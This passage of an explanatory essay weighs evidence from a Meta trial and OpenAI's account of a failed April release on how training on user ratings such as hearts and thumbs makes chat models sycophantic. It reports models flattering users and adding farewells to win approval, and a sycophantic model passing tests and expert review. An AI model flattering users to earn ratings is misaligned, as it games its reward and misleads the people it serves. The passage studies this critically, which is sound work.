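Meta's trial supports a causal conclusion because Meta trained the three versions identically apart from the weight on hearts and assigned users to them at random. However, it trained only one model at each weight, and two training runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models. Hearts, helpfulness scores and farewells all changed further at the higher weight, so these differences are unlikely to be accidental. Unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals did not follow that pattern, and their differences may be noise.

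The trial does not show whether users were better off. It measured live approval by heart reactions, which the company had trained the model to earn, and users who found the farewells irritating could not use a heart to say so. It is also unclear how far the results apply to thumbs ratings. A thumbs-down would let annoyed users rate a reply negatively, which might have stopped the farewells sooner, but it would not reduce flattery that people enjoy.

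OpenAI's account is not enough to estimate how strongly ratings affect a model, because the company changed several things at once and has not disclosed the weights. But the case shows that a sycophantic model can pass offline tests, an A/B test and expert review at a leading company and reach a product with 500 million weekly users. It also shows how a company can act when favourable ratings conflict with its experts' judgement, which Meta's trial was not designed to test.

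Both companies were reporting on their own products. Meta's paper gives enough detail for outsiders to recalculate its margins of error, but it omits the live rates of heart reactions behind the correlation of 0.95. OpenAI published its account within a week of the failure and described its conclusions as early. The main outside check on that account is the *New York Times* investigation, which relied partly on anonymous sources.

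OpenAI could still find out how much the ratings contributed by retraining the April model without the thumbs reward and running both models through the sycophancy tests it now has. The changes may have done harm only in combination, so a complete answer would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes OpenAI named (user feedback, memory and fresher data). OpenAI could test them all on fixed sets of conversations without releasing any to users.
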